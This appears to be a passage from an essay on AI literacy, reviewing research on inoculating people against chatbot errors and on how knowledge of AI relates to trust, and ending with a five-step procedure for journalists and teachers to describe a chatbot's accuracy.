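Some teachers let students see a chatbot fail. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a pilot in which 30 high school students experienced ChatGPT's limitations first-hand. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues for this approach using inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. The theory holds that people who encounter a weakened form of a misleading argument become better at resisting the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

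Users already run into chatbot errors without a teacher, with mixed results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports that interviewees who had come across false answers became more selective about when to trust a chatbot but didn't reject it altogether. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information, but few could describe a specific case, and the errors hadn't stopped them using chatbots. An error that a teacher plans as part of a lesson could be more memorable, especially if students have to find it themselves.

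Most experiments on inoculation have used social media posts and other fixed texts. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies of training against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 participants. People got better at recognising the technique, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Such training wouldn't help the cook much, because the claim that rice keeps for ten days isn't manipulative.

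Warnings are more relevant when somebody has set up a chatbot to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which participants learned that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that it may then give biased or selective information. They then discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their position. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. But some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good, so people who changed their minds less weren't necessarily better informed.

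### Whether people who know more trust chatbots more

Teaching people about AI could either reduce or increase their trust in it. Studies of who trusts AI seem to disagree, in large part because researchers measured different things.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more open to using it. This surprised most people. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

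In one of the studies, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Every ten additional correct answers on the test went with a rating about half a point lower. But a student who thought a chatbot's essay was good might still refuse to submit it because that would be cheating.

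People can be open to AI without thinking highly of its abilities. In another of the studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more open to it, but they also rated it as less capable and feared it more. They were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it, which is how Tully and colleagues explain their openness. People who knew less preferred AI more for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, but the pattern reversed for tasks such as calculation.

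The link is also weaker for chatbots than for AI in general. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported which AI products they had used in the past six months. People who knew less were much more likely to have tried image generators, health apps and similar products. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was small and could have been due to chance. It became clearer when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same personal characteristics as Tully and colleagues, so it may still exist.

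In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh directly about their trust in ChatGPT. Those who said they understood how language models work rated their trust at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the others (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge on trust, because the students judged their own understanding and the difference was only just statistically significant. The difference was larger for frequency of use, with students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rating their trust at 3.43 and the rest at 2.85.

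These two results could explain why a survey might find higher trust among graduates or technology workers. They may understand chatbots better, which goes with lower trust, but if they also use them more, which goes with higher trust, their overall trust could be higher or lower than other people's. In Edinburgh, computer science students trusted ChatGPT slightly more than other students did (3.29 compared with 3.11), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

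A programmer who knows how language models work and uses one every day might rate its abilities highly and trust it with code, but check every reference it gives and refuse to let it write a poem for her. Two researchers could therefore both describe her correctly even if one reported that experts trust AI more and the other that they trust it less.

None of these measures shows whether a user's trust in a chatbot is justified. Rismanchian and colleagues came closer by asking 568 undergraduates how likely a chatbot was to handle each of 17 tasks correctly, and trying each task five times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot. Students often overestimated the chatbots, but those who scored higher on the knowledge test made more accurate estimates. The tasks included counting and common-sense problems, which were known weaknesses at the time. A student who learned about those weaknesses then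 and hasn't tried a chatbot since may underestimate today's chatbots.

People who know more about AI can still be overconfident when they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. They misjudged their own performance with the chatbot, so they may still have judged the chatbot itself accurately.

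### A procedure for journalists and teachers

A journalist or teacher who wants to give people an accurate idea of a chatbot can follow five steps. Nobody seems to have tested them together, and some have better support than others.

1. Name the product and the date, and say whether web search was on. This step rests on judgement: readers picture different things when they see "AI", and products change.

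2. State the task tested, such as "questions about storing food" rather than "general knowledge". Trials support this indirectly. In the experiments by Vafa and Kelly and their colleagues, people assumed too readily that an AI that was good at one thing would be good at another. Chiang and Yin's warning, which described when the AI did worse, reduced reliance on wrong advice.

3. Give the error rate as a count, such as "4 wrong out of 50". Trials support giving people results, since Kelly and colleagues' workers corrected their estimates of an AI partner after seeing its true scores. Using a count is a judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on the MMLU test would mean to an everyday user. The number of questions matters too. A chatbot that makes no mistakes in 20 questions could still be wrong on as many as 14% of similar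 ones.

4. Show one success and one failure. This is mostly judgement. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons cover strengths as well as weaknesses, after their own text made students reject right answers. The failure should be one that looks plausible, because an absurd example teaches people to look for absurdity. The error rate should appear beside the two examples, or readers may conclude that the chatbot is wrong half the time. Teachers can go further and have students find the mistake themselves, an idea that the French workshop supports.

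5. Try the text on readers. Give it to half of them, chosen at random, then show everyone the same ten answers, some of them wrong, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. Trials support measuring decisions instead of opinions, since Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed but chose no better. A class of 30 is too small to detect a modest improvement, but a teacher can still ask students to explain the text in their own words and see what they have misunderstood.

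The text for the cook's chatbot could be as short as this example, which uses invented results: "In December 2026 we asked the free version, with web search on, 50 questions about storing food. It got 46 right and 4 wrong. It was right that our hard cheese was still good, but wrong that cooked rice keeps for ten days. The page it linked to gave four. If a wrong answer could make you ill, open the link." If readers then doubt the cheese answer as much as the rice answer, the text needs rewriting.
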